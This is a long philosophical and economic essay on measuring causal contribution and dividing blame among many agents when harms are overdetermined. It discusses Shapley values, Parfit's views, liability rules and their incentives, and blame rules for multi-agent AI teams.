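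Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that there is no such thing as an amount of causal contribution. When someone says that one thing was more of a cause than another, the reason will be something else that comes in degrees, such as how much poison a firm released or how negligent it was. We can then base blame on that directly and, in their phrase, cut out the middleman. They use their own paper as an example. Suppose one author had the idea, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. Each fact matters for some purpose, but asking who did "more causing" adds nothing.

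They also doubt that we could combine such measures into one overall ranking. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of merging several rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions at once. It must

- work for any set of rankings
- put one option above another whenever all the rankings do
- compare two options without regard to a third
- not simply copy one of the rankings.

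Baron and colleagues think a ranking of causes should meet all four, so they conclude that there is no coherent overall degree of causation.

This argument applies only partly to the Shapley value, because the Shapley value combines numbers on a common scale. Owen's formula averages an agent's chance of being pivotal over every value of *p*, and such an average can satisfy all four conditions. But it combines only different versions of one measure, and leaves out negligence, effort and the amount of poison. Giving every *p* the same weight is also a choice that the facts of the case don't determine.

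Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the opposite view. One objection to degrees of causation is that measures based on necessity and measures based on sufficiency can rank causes differently, as they do for a camper and an operator. Demirtas replies that moral theories also conflict about which acts are right, and hardly anyone concludes that rightness is an illusion. Giving up degrees of causation would also mean giving up useful comparisons. Historians ask whether nationalism did more than militarism to cause the First World War, and people who are often late for work want to know whether traffic or their own driving is mainly to blame, because the answer affects what they should change.

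These questions are sensible, but Baron and colleagues can accept them and answer with the more specific measures. Even if Demirtas is right, the Shapley value may not be the correct measure of causation. In one of Demirtas's examples, Suzy pours seven gallons of water into a tank that needs ten, Timmy pours in the other three, and nobody else has any. Demirtas thinks it natural to say that Suzy contributed more. If the players are Suzy and Timmy, the Shapley value gives them half each, because the tank can't be filled without both. It gives 7/10 and 3/10 only if we treat each gallon as a separate player.

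Demirtas also separates causation from moral credit. If ten teenagers push as hard as they can to free a trapped climber, and all of them are needed, the strongest may contribute most without deserving the most praise. So even with a true measure of causal contribution, we would need a further argument to divide blame by it.

### Splitting a bill

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether the railway bridge gives way at 16 units or at 20. They can settle this by testing a similar bridge. Now suppose they agree about the limit, but one thinks A should pay 2/3 of the damage and the other thinks A should pay 1/2, because A left half the weight. No test can settle this, because they disagree only about the principle for sharing the cost. The Shapley value is in this sense a convention, although the facts in v(S) still constrain it.

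A convention can still be a fair way to divide compensation. The owner of the bridge has one loss, and somebody has to decide how much of it each person pays. Treating equal contributors equally and compensating the owner in full are good reasons for a division, even if responsibility itself isn't a fixed total to be shared out. The operators in SERVER could agree in advance to use Shapley shares, with each operator as one player and a steady pace as the baseline. None of them could then change the players or the baseline to reduce its own payment.

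Courts don't always make payments follow causal shares. Luo and colleagues cite *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, a 2011 UK case about a cancer caused by asbestos. Exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general environment. If exposure never protects anyone and the comparison is free of confounding, only about 15% of people with both exposures and the disease would have avoided the disease without the exposure at work. The UK Supreme Court held the employer liable for all the damage because it had materially increased the risk.

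## Measuring the effect of a group instead of each member

The difference reward switches one agent at a time to the baseline, which is why it finds nothing in SERVER. We can also switch several agents at once. For any set of agents *S*, the group difference is

D_S = v(N) − v(N without S),

the harm as it was minus the harm with every agent in *S* at the baseline. If *S* contains one agent, this is that agent's difference reward. In SERVER, D_S is 0 for any one or two agents and 1 for any three or more. If a power cut had brought the service down, D_S would be 0 even for all five agents together, so the group difference separates two failures that look the same when we test the agents one by one.

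### Searching for repair sets

If removing three agents saves the service, so does removing those three and a fourth, and we learn nothing new by testing the larger set. We therefore look only for the minimal repair sets. We calculate D_S for each single agent, then each pair, then each set of three, and so on, skipping any set that contains a repair set we have already found.

In BRIDGE, removing A's weight leaves 6 units, which is enough for a collapse, and removing B's or C's leaves 9. Removing {A,B} or {A,C} leaves only 3 units, so the bridge holds. Removing {B,C} leaves A's 6 units, so the bridge still falls. We can skip the set of all three because it contains {A,B}.

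| Case | Sets that make no difference | Minimal repair sets | Sets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWO FIRES | {A}, {B} | {A,B} | 3 |
| TWO KEYS | none | {A}, {B} | 2 |
| POND | {B}, {C} | {A}, {B,C} | 4 |
| BRIDGE | {A}, {B}, {C}, {B,C} | {A,B}, {A,C} | 6 |
| SERVER | every single agent and every pair | each of the ten sets of three | 25 |

When *m* interchangeable agents act and the harm needs *k* of them, a repair must leave at most *k* − 1 active, so every minimal repair set has *m* − *k* + 1 members. In SERVER, where five agents act and three are enough, that is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. It is 2 in Green's asbestos example, where 21 companies each supplied one dose and 20 doses were enough to cause the disease. If 20 people push a bus over a cliff and 14 would have been enough, seven have to hold back, and those seven can be chosen in 77,520 ways.

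The number of tests the search takes depends mainly on redundancy. With 30 agents, finding every repair set of one or two members takes at most 465 tests. If any 15 of the 30 are enough to cause the harm, the smallest repair sets have 16 members, and we would have to rule out more than 600 million smaller sets first. If we know the agents are interchangeable, we need only 16 tests, one for each size.

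If one repair set is enough, a faster method works whenever extra acts never reduce the harm. We start with everyone at the baseline and put the agents' real acts back one at a time, leaving out any act that would bring the harm back. This takes one test per agent, but the order affects the answer. In POND, putting A back first leaves {B,C} as the repair set, while putting B and C back first leaves {A}. This difference should matter a good deal to someone assigning blame, though an engineer who needs to restore a service may not care which set the method finds.

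### Parfit's smallest group

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used a version of this calculation to judge whether acts are wrong. In an example from the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit uses the but-for account of harm, so neither X nor Y harms the victim. If only the effects of single acts mattered, neither would have acted wrongly, which Parfit considers absurd. Looking only at those effects is the second of the five mistakes. On Parfit's view, an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

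That requires a rule for who belongs to the set. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but this doesn't make Astaire one of the killers. Parfit chooses the smallest group for which it is true that the victim would have lived if they had all acted differently. In TWO FIRES this group is the two campers. An agent that kept to a steady pace in SERVER would be left out of the minimal repair sets for the same reason as Astaire.

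Two further examples show that who belongs to the group depends on how people would have responded to each other. In both, X tricks someone into drinking a poison that brings a painful death within minutes, and Y kills the victim painlessly before it works. In the first, Y would have killed the victim even without the poison, so the group consists of X and Y. In the second, Y knows that the victim is about to die and kills only to save someone else's life. Y would have done nothing without the poison, so the group consists of X alone.

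The search gives this second answer only if we let Y respond to the change. If we keep Y's act as it was, the victim still dies without the poison, and the search returns both X and Y. An investigator faces the same choice with AI agents that react to each other. Deleting one agent's messages from a log and rerunning the later agents can produce different repair sets than deleting the messages and keeping the later agents' actions fixed.

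Parfit's view about groups owes something to the philosopher Frank Jackson, who pointed out that a group can have an option that none of its members has. No agent in SERVER could have kept the service up by its own choice, but the five together could have. Jackson did not go on to say that each member acted wrongly. He held that the morality of an act depends on the difference the act makes. According to Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson also argued that consequentialists need not avoid what Parfit calls the second mistake.

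Neil Feit developed the idea into a theory of "plural harm", in which several events together harm someone although none of them does alone. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, compare this with pearls that form a circle when no single pearl does. In the simple version they start from, some events together harm a person if the person would have been better off had none of them happened, and the same isn't true of any smaller selection of those events. For an all-or-nothing harm, the sets of events that meet this definition are the minimal repair sets.

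### Problems with the smallest group

There may be more than one smallest group. In one of Parfit's cases, five people stand on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners, when four would have been heavy enough. Any two of the five could have prevented the rescue by staying away, so there are ten smallest groups, as there are in SERVER. Parfit said that the rule needed a further claim to deal with such cases.

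The ten groups also have the wrong members for a theory of who acted together. A repair set contains people who could have stopped the harm, but those people could not always have caused it by themselves. For example, two of the 21 asbestos companies could have prevented the disease, but their 10 units could not have caused it. Similarly, two people on the platform could not have raised the lift, so it would be odd to say that two of them together saved the miners. The difference does not show in SERVER because both kinds of set have three members there.

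In POND, much depends on what "smallest" means. If it means the fewest people, firm A is the whole group, and B and C are in the same position as Astaire. That seems wrong, because the fish would also have lived if B and C had both held back. If it means only that nobody in the group is superfluous, {A} and {B,C} both qualify. The search uses the second reading.

Feit dealt with overlapping harmful groups by adding a rule that any combination of harmful groups is itself harmful. Carlson and colleagues illustrate this with three people who each shoot a victim, where any two shots are fatal and one alone would do no injury. Under the simple version, each pair of shots is harmful, but all three together are not. Under the added rule, all three together are harmful too. In SERVER, this rule combines the ten sets of three into one group of all five agents. The proof that links repair sets to sufficient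 sets shows that these are also the agents that pass the NESS test.

Combining groups can produce a contradiction when acts can both help and hurt. In an example from Carlson and colleagues, a man with a headache takes two pills, though either one alone would have cured him without side effects. Together they cure the headache but give him mild heartburn. Given that he took one pill, he would have been better off without the other, so each pill harms him and, by Feit's rule, so does the pair. But without both pills he would still have the headache, so by the matching rule for benefits the pair also benefits him overall. Carlson and colleagues regard this contradiction as fatal to the theory. It can't arise in our five cases, where removing an act never makes anything worse, but it could arise in a system where one agent's retry fixes a problem and a second retry creates a new one.

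The simple version has the opposite problem in TWO KEYS. Carlson and colleagues describe two people who inject a victim with different substances, each harmless alone and deadly in combination. The two seem to harm the victim together. Yet each injection is a repair set by itself, so the pair is not minimal, and the simple version counts each injection as harmful but not the two together. Feit's rule for combining groups does count the pair as harmful, but it also counts a mosquito bite and an unrelated insult as a single harmful group.

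Choosing a minimal group can still include someone who was uninvolved. Suppose X shoots a man dead and Y then fires into the body, as Y would have done anyway. The man would have lived only if neither had fired, so both belong to the smallest group, even though he was already dead when Y fired. Carlson and colleagues take such cases as evidence that no test based purely on what would have happened can define harm. A practical search can avoid the problem by first discarding acts like Y's, as Du and Chen's system does.

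Petersson objects at an earlier step. To test whether X harms the victim, we imagine the nearest situation in which X doesn't shoot, and in that situation Y still does. By the same standard, to test whether the set of both shots harms the victim, we should imagine the nearest situation in which that set doesn't occur. Removing one shot is enough for that, and the victim still dies, so the group makes no difference either.

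The definition of D_S avoids this by requiring every member of *S* to switch. That requirement is harmless for an engineer, since slowing down three named agents at once is a clear intervention. Petersson's point matters more for the moral argument, because if we assume that all the members change, we can't present the result as just the ordinary test for harm applied to a larger unit.

### When blame reaches no member

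Suppose the five agents together brought down the service, but an agent deserves blame only for a difference it made itself. The group is then to blame for all of the harm and each member for none of it. Braham and van Hees call an outcome a "responsibility void" when we can hold no individual responsible for it. A court or a developer can do little with such a finding, because penalties have to fall on somebody.

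Parfit first held that membership in the group is enough to make each act wrong. Four years later, in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew this appeal to groups, writing, "I now believe that the mistake was mine." He distinguished what an agent ought to do given all the facts from what it ought to do given what it has reason to believe. In the first sense, the two shooters together act wrongly, though neither does so individually. But blame depends on the second sense and applies only to individuals, so Parfit assessed each shooter by what that person knew and intended.

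If neither man knew about the other, both attempted murder, and Parfit saw no injustice in punishing each as severely as a successful murderer. They don't each deserve half the blame, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide. If they planned the killing together, each made it more likely that the other would shoot, so the planning was wrong because of that effect, whether or not we consider the group.

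That leaves people who act separately, each expecting the others to act too. Parfit pictures their choices as a landscape where better outcomes are higher up. The shooters stand in a flat valley, where one person holding fire changes nothing, but they would reach higher ground if enough of them did so. Since a shooter loses nothing by holding fire alone, each ought to do it if there is the slightest chance that enough others will too.

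The argument is good when agents lose nothing by holding back, but it weakens quickly once they lose something. In the 25-agent service that fails at 15, each agent's chance of being pivotal was about 1 in 22,000 when they all sent bursts 90% of the time. On this reasoning, an agent would do better to carry on if slowing down meant a loss to it greater than 1/22,000 of the total harm. Parfit recognised that even a small loss changes the problem, because someone who holds back alone then makes things slightly worse.

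When everyone is certain that the harm will happen anyway, the argument from chances gives no reason to hold back. Parfit then looks at why each person acted. A shooter may have wanted to shield a colleague from sole responsibility for the death, or may have been following orders, and some such motives deserve blame. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also locates the difference in the agents' intentions, and rejects the view that an act is wrong directly because of what its group brings about. This reply works better for people than for the agents in SERVER, which may have no plan about the outage. Their operators' instructions and any warnings they received are easier to examine.

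Petersson explains the wrongness of each act by what that act does. Each of the two shots starts a process that would kill the victim unless the other shot did so first. This tendency to cause the death explains both why the shot is wrong and why it belongs to the group, so the shot is not wrong merely because it belongs to the group. The account fits TWO FIRES well. It is harder to apply to SERVER, where one agent's bursts would not bring down the service even if nothing interfered with them, and they tend to do harm only because of what the others are doing.

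### A reason that depends on the chance of taking part

Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, look for a reason against contributing to a harm that applies even when the agent knows their contribution will make no difference. In their example, Robinson lives on an island in a lake. Tom and 50 other people shovel garden waste into the lake, and the water rises and drowns Robinson, though forty loads would have been enough to kill him.

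A sceptic can say that Tom has no reason to hold back, because Robinson dies either way. On this view, our discomfort may just be a habit formed by cases where such acts do make a difference, or a suspicion that nobody could be so sure about the other 50. Barry and Øverland don't claim to refute this, but they point out that if someone could save Robinson only by imposing a burden on the shovellers, it seems permissible to impose more on them than on an uninvolved passer-by. The sceptic has to explain why, if the shovellers had no duty to avoid joining in.

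They propose that the strength of the reason depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely the agent is to be among those whose acts cause it. If 51 people shovel and the first 40 loads flood the island, Tom's chance is 40/51, or about 78%. The chance falls as more people join and rises with the number of loads needed to flood the island.

For *m* interchangeable agents and a threshold of *k*, the chance is *k*/*m*. It would be 3/5 for each agent in SERVER and 15/25, also 3/5, for each of the 25 agents in the larger service. This is far higher than the 1 in 22,000 chance of being pivotal. Like Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, these chances are not shares, because in SERVER they add up to 3.

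The fraction makes sense only if some of the acts contribute nothing, like requests that reach a service after it has already failed. Barry and Øverland say that if all 51 loads landed at the same moment and from the same distance, part of every load would help to flood the island. Everyone would contribute, so Tom's chance of contributing, as the proposal is worded, should be 1. The fires in TWO FIRES merge and the weights in BRIDGE press down together, so applying the fraction to them requires further argument.

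Barry and Øverland accept that this reason is weaker than the reason against making a difference to a death. Someone who fires a revolver with one bullet in 51 chambers has a 1/51 chance of killing the victim. So does each of 51 people who shovel waste when a single load is enough to kill, but only firing the revolver could change whether the victim lives. Tom may therefore shovel his waste into the lake if that is the only way to save another person from drowning, though he could not if Robinson's life depended on whether he shovelled. He may not do it just to help a friend tidy her garden.

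They also conclude that compensation is due first from the people whose acts did the damage. If nobody can tell who those people were, everyone who joined in should pay an equal share, adjusted for those who were more culpable or more likely to have contributed. For SERVER without logs, this gives 1/5 each. The Shapley value gives the same shares, but the reason here is that all five wrongfully risked helping to cause the failure, so none is owed the benefit of the doubt.

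### Is each act a cause, or only the collection?

Barry and Øverland's proposal assumes that one act among many can help bring about an overdetermined harm. Philosophers of causation disagree about this. Suppose two vandals throw rocks that hit a window at the same instant, and either rock would have shattered it. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) uses "individualism" for the view that each throw is a cause. Collectivism is the view that only the two throws together are a cause.

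The but-for test supports collectivism, since the window would have survived if neither throw had happened but would still have broken if only one had. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition also supports collectivism, because it treats each fire in TWO FIRES as only part of a cause. The NESS test supports individualism. Schaffer gives four arguments for individualism, though he thinks the pair is probably a cause as well.

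First, each throw has the features we expect of a cause. Someone who knows about only one throw can predict that the window will break and explain why it did. Throwing that rock sooner or harder would have made the window break sooner or more violently. A judge would also blame each vandal for the broken window, but Schaffer suggests that a collectivist could allow at most a charge of attempted vandalism.

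In the second argument, Schaffer points out that an unbroken process runs from each throw to the shattering glass. When one rock arrives before another, most theories use such a process to identify the rock that broke the window. The late rock's process stops short, so it isn't a cause. Schaffer thinks that if a complete process distinguishes causes from backups in that case, both of the simultaneous throws should count as causes.

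Schaffer then asks collectivists what each rock does individually. If it does nothing, it is mysterious how the two rocks together can break the window. If it causes part of the shattering, its contribution was large enough to have broken the window alone, and it is hard to see why the throw isn't a cause.

The last argument is about how we describe such cases. People tend to see nine separate causes when they hear about nine riflemen, but one cause when they hear about a firing squad. An individualist can say that people see one cause in the firing squad because we often pick out one cause and ignore the others, as when we mention a match but not the oxygen. Schaffer finds no similar way for a collectivist to explain why people see nine causes in the nine riflemen.

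One collectivist reply comes from the philosopher D. H. Mellor, who argued that causes must raise the probability of their effects. A second rock can't do this if the first is already certain to break the window. Schaffer answers that some causes lower the probability of their effects. A determined vandal with a weak arm may scare off a timid one with a strong arm, which makes the window less likely to break, and then break it anyway. But Schaffer accepts that the expected effect of a particular act depends on whether the act makes the outcome more likely. An agent deciding whether to send a burst mainly needs to know whether the burst would do so.

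I think the collectivist's best reply is to the argument about powers, and it uses the pearl example. Pearls can together form a circle that no single pearl forms, and there is nothing mysterious about that, so a group may also be able to do what its members can't. SERVER makes this more convincing than the two rocks do. One agent's bursts are not enough to cause a failure, so a collectivist can say that each agent causes part of the load, but only three or more agents together cause the failure.

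Schaffer can reply that we call the straw that breaks the camel's back a cause, even though it adds only a straw's weight. But that straw was decisive, and no agent in SERVER is. His reply about processes is better, because every agent's requests reached the service and used some of its capacity. That supports individualism about a physical load, but it is less persuasive for a vote, where only a counting rule links each ballot to the result.

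Part of the dispute disappears if we describe the effect more exactly. Bernstein's *Overdetermination Underdetermined* explains that removing one rock removes some of the force, so the window would have shattered a little differently. Both throws were necessary for the exact way it broke, which makes them joint causes instead of redundant ones. Taken to an extreme, this approach counts too many things as causes. Schaffer notes that a dog barking in the distance makes some tiny difference to exactly how a murder happens. A moderate version is useful for SERVER. If the owners care about how long the service was down, and each extra agent lengthened the outage by two minutes, then each made a two-minute difference even though none could have prevented the failure.

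## What each rule gives agents a reason to do

Agents who must pay for the blame they receive may change how they act, and some rules encourage worse choices. Suppose we add a cost of prevention to TWO FIRES, so that each of the two agents, A and B, must spend 30 to take care. The victim suffers a harm of 100 if either agent is careless, and the same harm if both are. The total cost is 60 if both agents are careful, 100 if both are careless and 130 if only one is careful, so it is best if both take care.

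Under a but-for penalty, a careless agent pays 100 if its own care would have prevented the harm, and nothing otherwise. Alternatively, the careless agents could split the harm equally. The table shows A's total cost, including the cost of care.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 30 | 30 |
| A is careless, but-for penalty | 100 | 0 |
| A is careless, split penalty | 100 | 50 |

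Under the but-for penalty, A's cheapest choice is to do whatever B does. Both being careful is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. But both being careless is also an equilibrium. Care by either one alone would not have changed the outcome, so neither pays, and the victim bears the whole loss. The agents prefer this equilibrium because it costs them nothing instead of 30 each. Under the split penalty, care is cheaper for A whatever B does, so both being careful is the only equilibrium.

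### When but-for liability fails

In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell proved that, under the but-for requirement, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone takes the right amount of care. Many economists concluded that courts had no reason to relax the requirement when causes are redundant. Wright pointed out that courts relax it anyway and took this as evidence against the economic theory. Lando and Schweizer reply that the economists had overlooked a second equilibrium.

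They find that a bad equilibrium can exist when the harm is sub-modular, meaning that one agent's carelessness adds less harm if the other agent is careless too. In their example, pollution from one firm kills 70 fish, and pollution from two kills 100. Each fish is worth 1, and each firm can avoid polluting at a cost of 49. If both pollute, each adds only 30 deaths, so each pays 30, which is less than 49. Both firms therefore keep polluting, though they could have saved fish worth 100 for 98. This failure cannot occur when one agent's carelessness adds more harm if the other is careless too, as in TWO KEYS.

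The general result, which Lando and Schweizer call the compensation principle, has a short proof. Suppose each agent has a standard of care, set so that total costs are lowest when everyone meets their standards, and an agent that meets its standard pays no penalty. In any equilibrium, an agent's spending on care plus its penalty can't exceed the cost of meeting its standard, or it would switch to meeting it. If the penalties cover all the harm beyond what would occur if everyone met their standards, adding up over the agents shows that care and harm together cost no more than they would in that case. Every equilibrium is therefore efficient. Conversely, if the penalties fall short for some combination of acts, that combination is an inefficient equilibrium for some costs of care.

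The standards agents must meet matter as much as the total penalty. Suppose the failure in SERVER costs 100 and slowing down costs each agent 30. The cheapest way to prevent the failure is for three agents to slow down, at a cost of 90, while two keep sending bursts. If all five send bursts and split the harm equally, each pays 20, so none has a reason to slow down, even though the penalties cover the whole harm. But if the operator names three agents that must slow down, and only those three can be penalized, each would pay at least 33⅓ for ignoring the instruction, which is more than the 30 it costs to slow down.

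Both the NESS test and the Shapley value satisfy the compensation principle when agents act at the same time. Lando and Schweizer nevertheless prefer the Shapley value, partly because it allows for degrees of causation and satisfies the fairness axioms. Neither reason concerns incentives. Their remaining reason concerns acts that cancel each other out. A doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, a loss of 10. A nurse carelessly fails to give it, so the patient survives but suffers a loss of health worth 1 from the untreated disease. The NESS test makes the nurse liable for everything, because the lack of treatment caused the actual injury. The Shapley values are

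- doctor: ½(10) + ½(0) = 5
- nurse: ½(1) + ½(1 − 10) = −4.

Since nobody can owe a negative amount and the patient lost only 1, the doctor pays 1 and the nurse pays nothing. This gives the doctor a reason to be careful, which the NESS test does not. But it also lets the nurse off because of a lucky accident, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

The bad equilibrium may be less common in practice than in the model. In the care game, A does better to take care under the but-for penalty if it thinks B is more than 30% likely to be careful. Lando and Schweizer cite experiments with similar games in which most people at first chose the equivalent of carelessness and moved towards the safer choice only after several rounds. The bad equilibrium can also disappear when accidents are rare and independent. Suppose care costs 3, and each careless agent has a separate 10% chance of causing the harm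 of 100. If both are careless, each is the only cause 9% of the time and expects to pay 9, so care is worthwhile. This is less reassuring if the agents run the same model and tend to fail together. The analysis also leaves out agents that act in turn. Hidden agreements to be careless together would make the bad equilibrium more likely.

### Sharing in proportion to risk

A careful agent pays nothing in the care game, but under strict liability injurers pay even if they were careful. Courts applying strict liability often divide the damages by how risky each injurer's conduct was. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem 2014) shows that this can lead injurers to take too little care or too much.

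In their example, two manufacturers each make one component of a product. A component is defective with probability 1/3 if its maker takes care and 2/3 if not. Care costs 16, and an accident costs 90. If only one maker takes care, that maker pays a third of the damages.

| | Harm needs both defects | Either defect is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if neither, one or both take care | 40, 20, 10 | 80, 70, 50 |
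| Cheapest outcome overall | one takes care (total 36) | neither takes care (total 80) |
| What the makers do | neither takes care (total 40) | both take care (total 82) |

When the harm needs both defects, a maker that takes care while the other doesn't pays 16 plus a third of 20, or 22⅔. It would pay only 20 if neither took care, so it free-rides. When either defect is enough, a maker that takes care alone pays 16 plus a third of 70, or 39⅓, slightly less than the 40 it would pay if neither took care. Each maker then takes care partly to shift liability to the other, and each ends up paying 41 instead of 40.

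Correcting this requires giving the careful maker less than a third of the liability when the harm needs both defects, and more when either is enough. Guttel and Leshem accept that this conflicts with fairness, because neither maker controls how the two components interact. The problem doesn't arise under a negligence rule with the right standard, since a maker that meets the standard pays nothing. Even a very unequal division then works. If A would owe 90% of a harm of 100 and care costs 20, A takes care, which leaves B to pay for the whole harm unless B takes care too.

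Van Velthoven and van Wijck (2009) show in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* that proportional shares do give agents the right incentives when risks simply add up. Suppose a harm of 100 has a 2% background risk, and carelessness by A and B adds 3 and 5 percentage points. If both are careless and the harm happens, A pays 3/10 of it, or 30. A's expected payment is 10% × 30 = 3, which equals the expected harm that A added.

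Overdetermined harms are not additive in this way. For non-additive risks, van Velthoven and van Wijck find that a proportional rule still has an efficient equilibrium, and almost always only one, if the agents act independently and at the same time. But a third party such as the state must collect any surplus or cover any shortfall, and the rule can fail when agents cooperate or act in turn. They also describe Miceli and Segerson's rule, which charges each injurer the actual harm minus the harm that would have occurred without them. Used as a fine, this is the same as the difference reward, so it leaves both agents in the care game free to be careless.

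### Blame for a team's lost performance

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study the same conflict in teams of agents that make a series of decisions. Let J(π) be the total reward the team can expect if its members follow the policies π, with later rewards counting for less. If π* are the best possible policies and π_b are the ones the agents actually followed, the loss to be divided is

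Δ = J(π*) − J(π_b).

For any group *S*, they define Δ_S as the most the team's score could have risen if only the members of *S* had changed their policies. This is the group difference, with the group's best response as the baseline. They consider four requirements for a rule. Three are Shapley axioms applied to this loss: the blame adds up to Δ, equal contributors get equal blame, and an agent that adds nothing to any group's possible improvement gets none. The fourth, which they call performance monotonicity, is new. If the other agents' policies stay the same, an agent that switches to a policy giving the team an equal or higher score must not get more blame. They prove that no rule can meet all four, using a game in which two agents each choose action 0, 1 or 2. The table gives the team's reward.

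| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents play 0. The team scores 0 when it could have scored 2, and either agent could have closed the gap by playing 2. The agents are in the same position, so each gets a blame of 1. Now suppose agent 1 plays 1 instead. The score rises to 0.9 and the gap shrinks to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer improve the score and adds nothing to what agent 1 could achieve alone, so it gets no blame. Agent 1 must then take all 1.1, so its blame goes up even though it made the team better off.

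The conflict doesn't depend on using the best response as the baseline. If we fix action 2 as the baseline, the first situation has the structure of TWO KEYS, with a harm of 2 that requires both agents. In the second, agent 1 causes a harm of 1.1 whatever agent 2 does. Blaming agent 1 for all of that harm seems reasonable as a description of who did what, and is a problem only when we use the blame as an incentive. An agent that could easily find action 2 would still choose it, because its blame would then be 0. The rule is more likely to mislead an agent that improves in small steps, or one for which action 2 is too burdensome.

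Performance monotonicity, which is intended to encourage good performance, has the same limitation as factored rewards. It rules out penalizing an agent more for joining in a harm that the others are already enough to cause. In the care game, if B is careless, A's penalty is the same whether or not A takes care. A would therefore save the 30 by being careless too, so the bad equilibrium remains.

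### Average participation

As a compromise, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation. They count an agent as pivotal if adding it to at least one group would increase what that group could achieve. For every group, they divide the possible improvement equally among its pivotal members, and then average over all the groups. A pivotal agent's blame is

β_i = [1 / (2ⁿ − 1)] × Σ Δ_S / (number of pivotal agents in S),

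where *n* is the number of agents and the sum runs over every group that contains *i*. An agent that isn't pivotal gets 0. Taking the harm as the loss in performance, the five cases come out as follows.

| Case | Average participation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| TWO FIRES | 1/6 each | 1/3 |
| TWO KEYS | 1/2 each | 1 |
| POND | A 1/3, B 4/21, C 4/21 | 5/7 |
| BRIDGE | A 4/21, B 5/42, C 5/42 | 3/7 |
| SERVER | 16/155 each | 16/31 |

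The total blame never exceeds the loss, and it falls as more agents would have had to change. Unlike the Shapley value, average participation gives different results for TWO FIRES and TWO KEYS. It satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies as long as the same agents stay pivotal. In the game from the proof, it gives the right incentive, because agent 1's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73 when agent 1 improves the score. But if we replace every 0.9 in the table with 0.3, the same improvement raises agent 1's blame from 1 to about 1.13.

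Average participation doesn't solve the care game either. If both agents are careless, each pays a sixth of 100, or about 17, which is less than the 30 it would spend on care. The Shapley value charges each of them 50, which removes the equilibrium where both are careless, but it violates performance monotonicity.

### Two experiments with simulated teams

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity in a gridworld, a simulated 8 × 8 grid on which two agents controlled one moving figure. Agent 1 normally chose the moves but sometimes misjudged which cells carried penalties. Agent 2 could override a move with a better one, for a penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for entering the worst cells. Agent 2 learned when to override from a model of agent 1's behaviour, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy.

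Agent 2 performs best when its model of agent 1 is correct, so a rule that encourages good performance should blame it least then. Average participation and marginal contribution (how much changing one agent alone could improve the outcome) did blame it least, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values did not. The conflict in the proof can therefore also affect an agent whose policy is already the best response to its partner.

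The other experiment used four agents moving along a graph with an upper and a lower level. At each scored step, the team gained 1 if enough agents chose the lower level and lost 1 if not. All four always chose the upper level. The agents had weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the threshold was 1, 7, 9 or 10, so fixing the failure required at least one, two, three or four agents respectively. We can use these weights to calculate the total blame as a fraction of the loss.

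| Fewest agents that could fix it | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf | Average participation | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/4 | 2/15 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/15 | 1 |

When any agent could have fixed the failure alone, marginal contribution assigns the team four times as much blame as it lost, but it assigns none when the repair takes two agents. In the two-agent case, the Banzhaf value assigns too much blame in total, while the Shapley total stays the same. Triantafyllou and colleagues also tried a rule that assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than that group could have fixed. This rule also assigns no blame when the repair takes two agents, because no agent could have fixed anything alone.

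An investigator often has to estimate the agents' policies from limited records. Triantafyllou and colleagues think this uncertainty should not increase anyone's blame. They name this principle after William Blackstone, the jurist who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. For the Shapley value, they calculate each agent's blame under every plausible set of policies and use the lowest figure. This protects agents from excessive blame but usually leaves part of the loss unassigned, and they warn that lower penalties can encourage bad behaviour. Under uncertainty, average participation stayed closest to its true values, while the total blame assigned by marginal contribution fell to zero even with fairly small errors.

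These results date from 2021, but the same conflict affects newer measures. The degree of responsibility that Mu and Najib proposed in 2026 is a Shapley value. Scaling the rewards in the proof to probabilities shows that an agent's degree can rise when the agent makes a crash less likely. Agent 1's degree would rise from 0.5 to 0.55 as the chance of a crash fell from 1 to 0.55. Mu and Najib let agents weigh their responsibility against their reward when choosing a strategy, so this rise could discourage an agent from making a crash less likely.

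Triantafyllou and colleagues suggested looking for the actual causes of particular outcomes as a next step. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does this for teams whose members each see only part of the situation. Finding the exact causes is computationally intractable, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) presents a method that searches a tree of possible changes, discards unpromising branches and works within a fixed limit on computation. Even when the causes are known, anyone who has to divide a loss still faces the conflict between the four requirements.

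### People who think they make no difference

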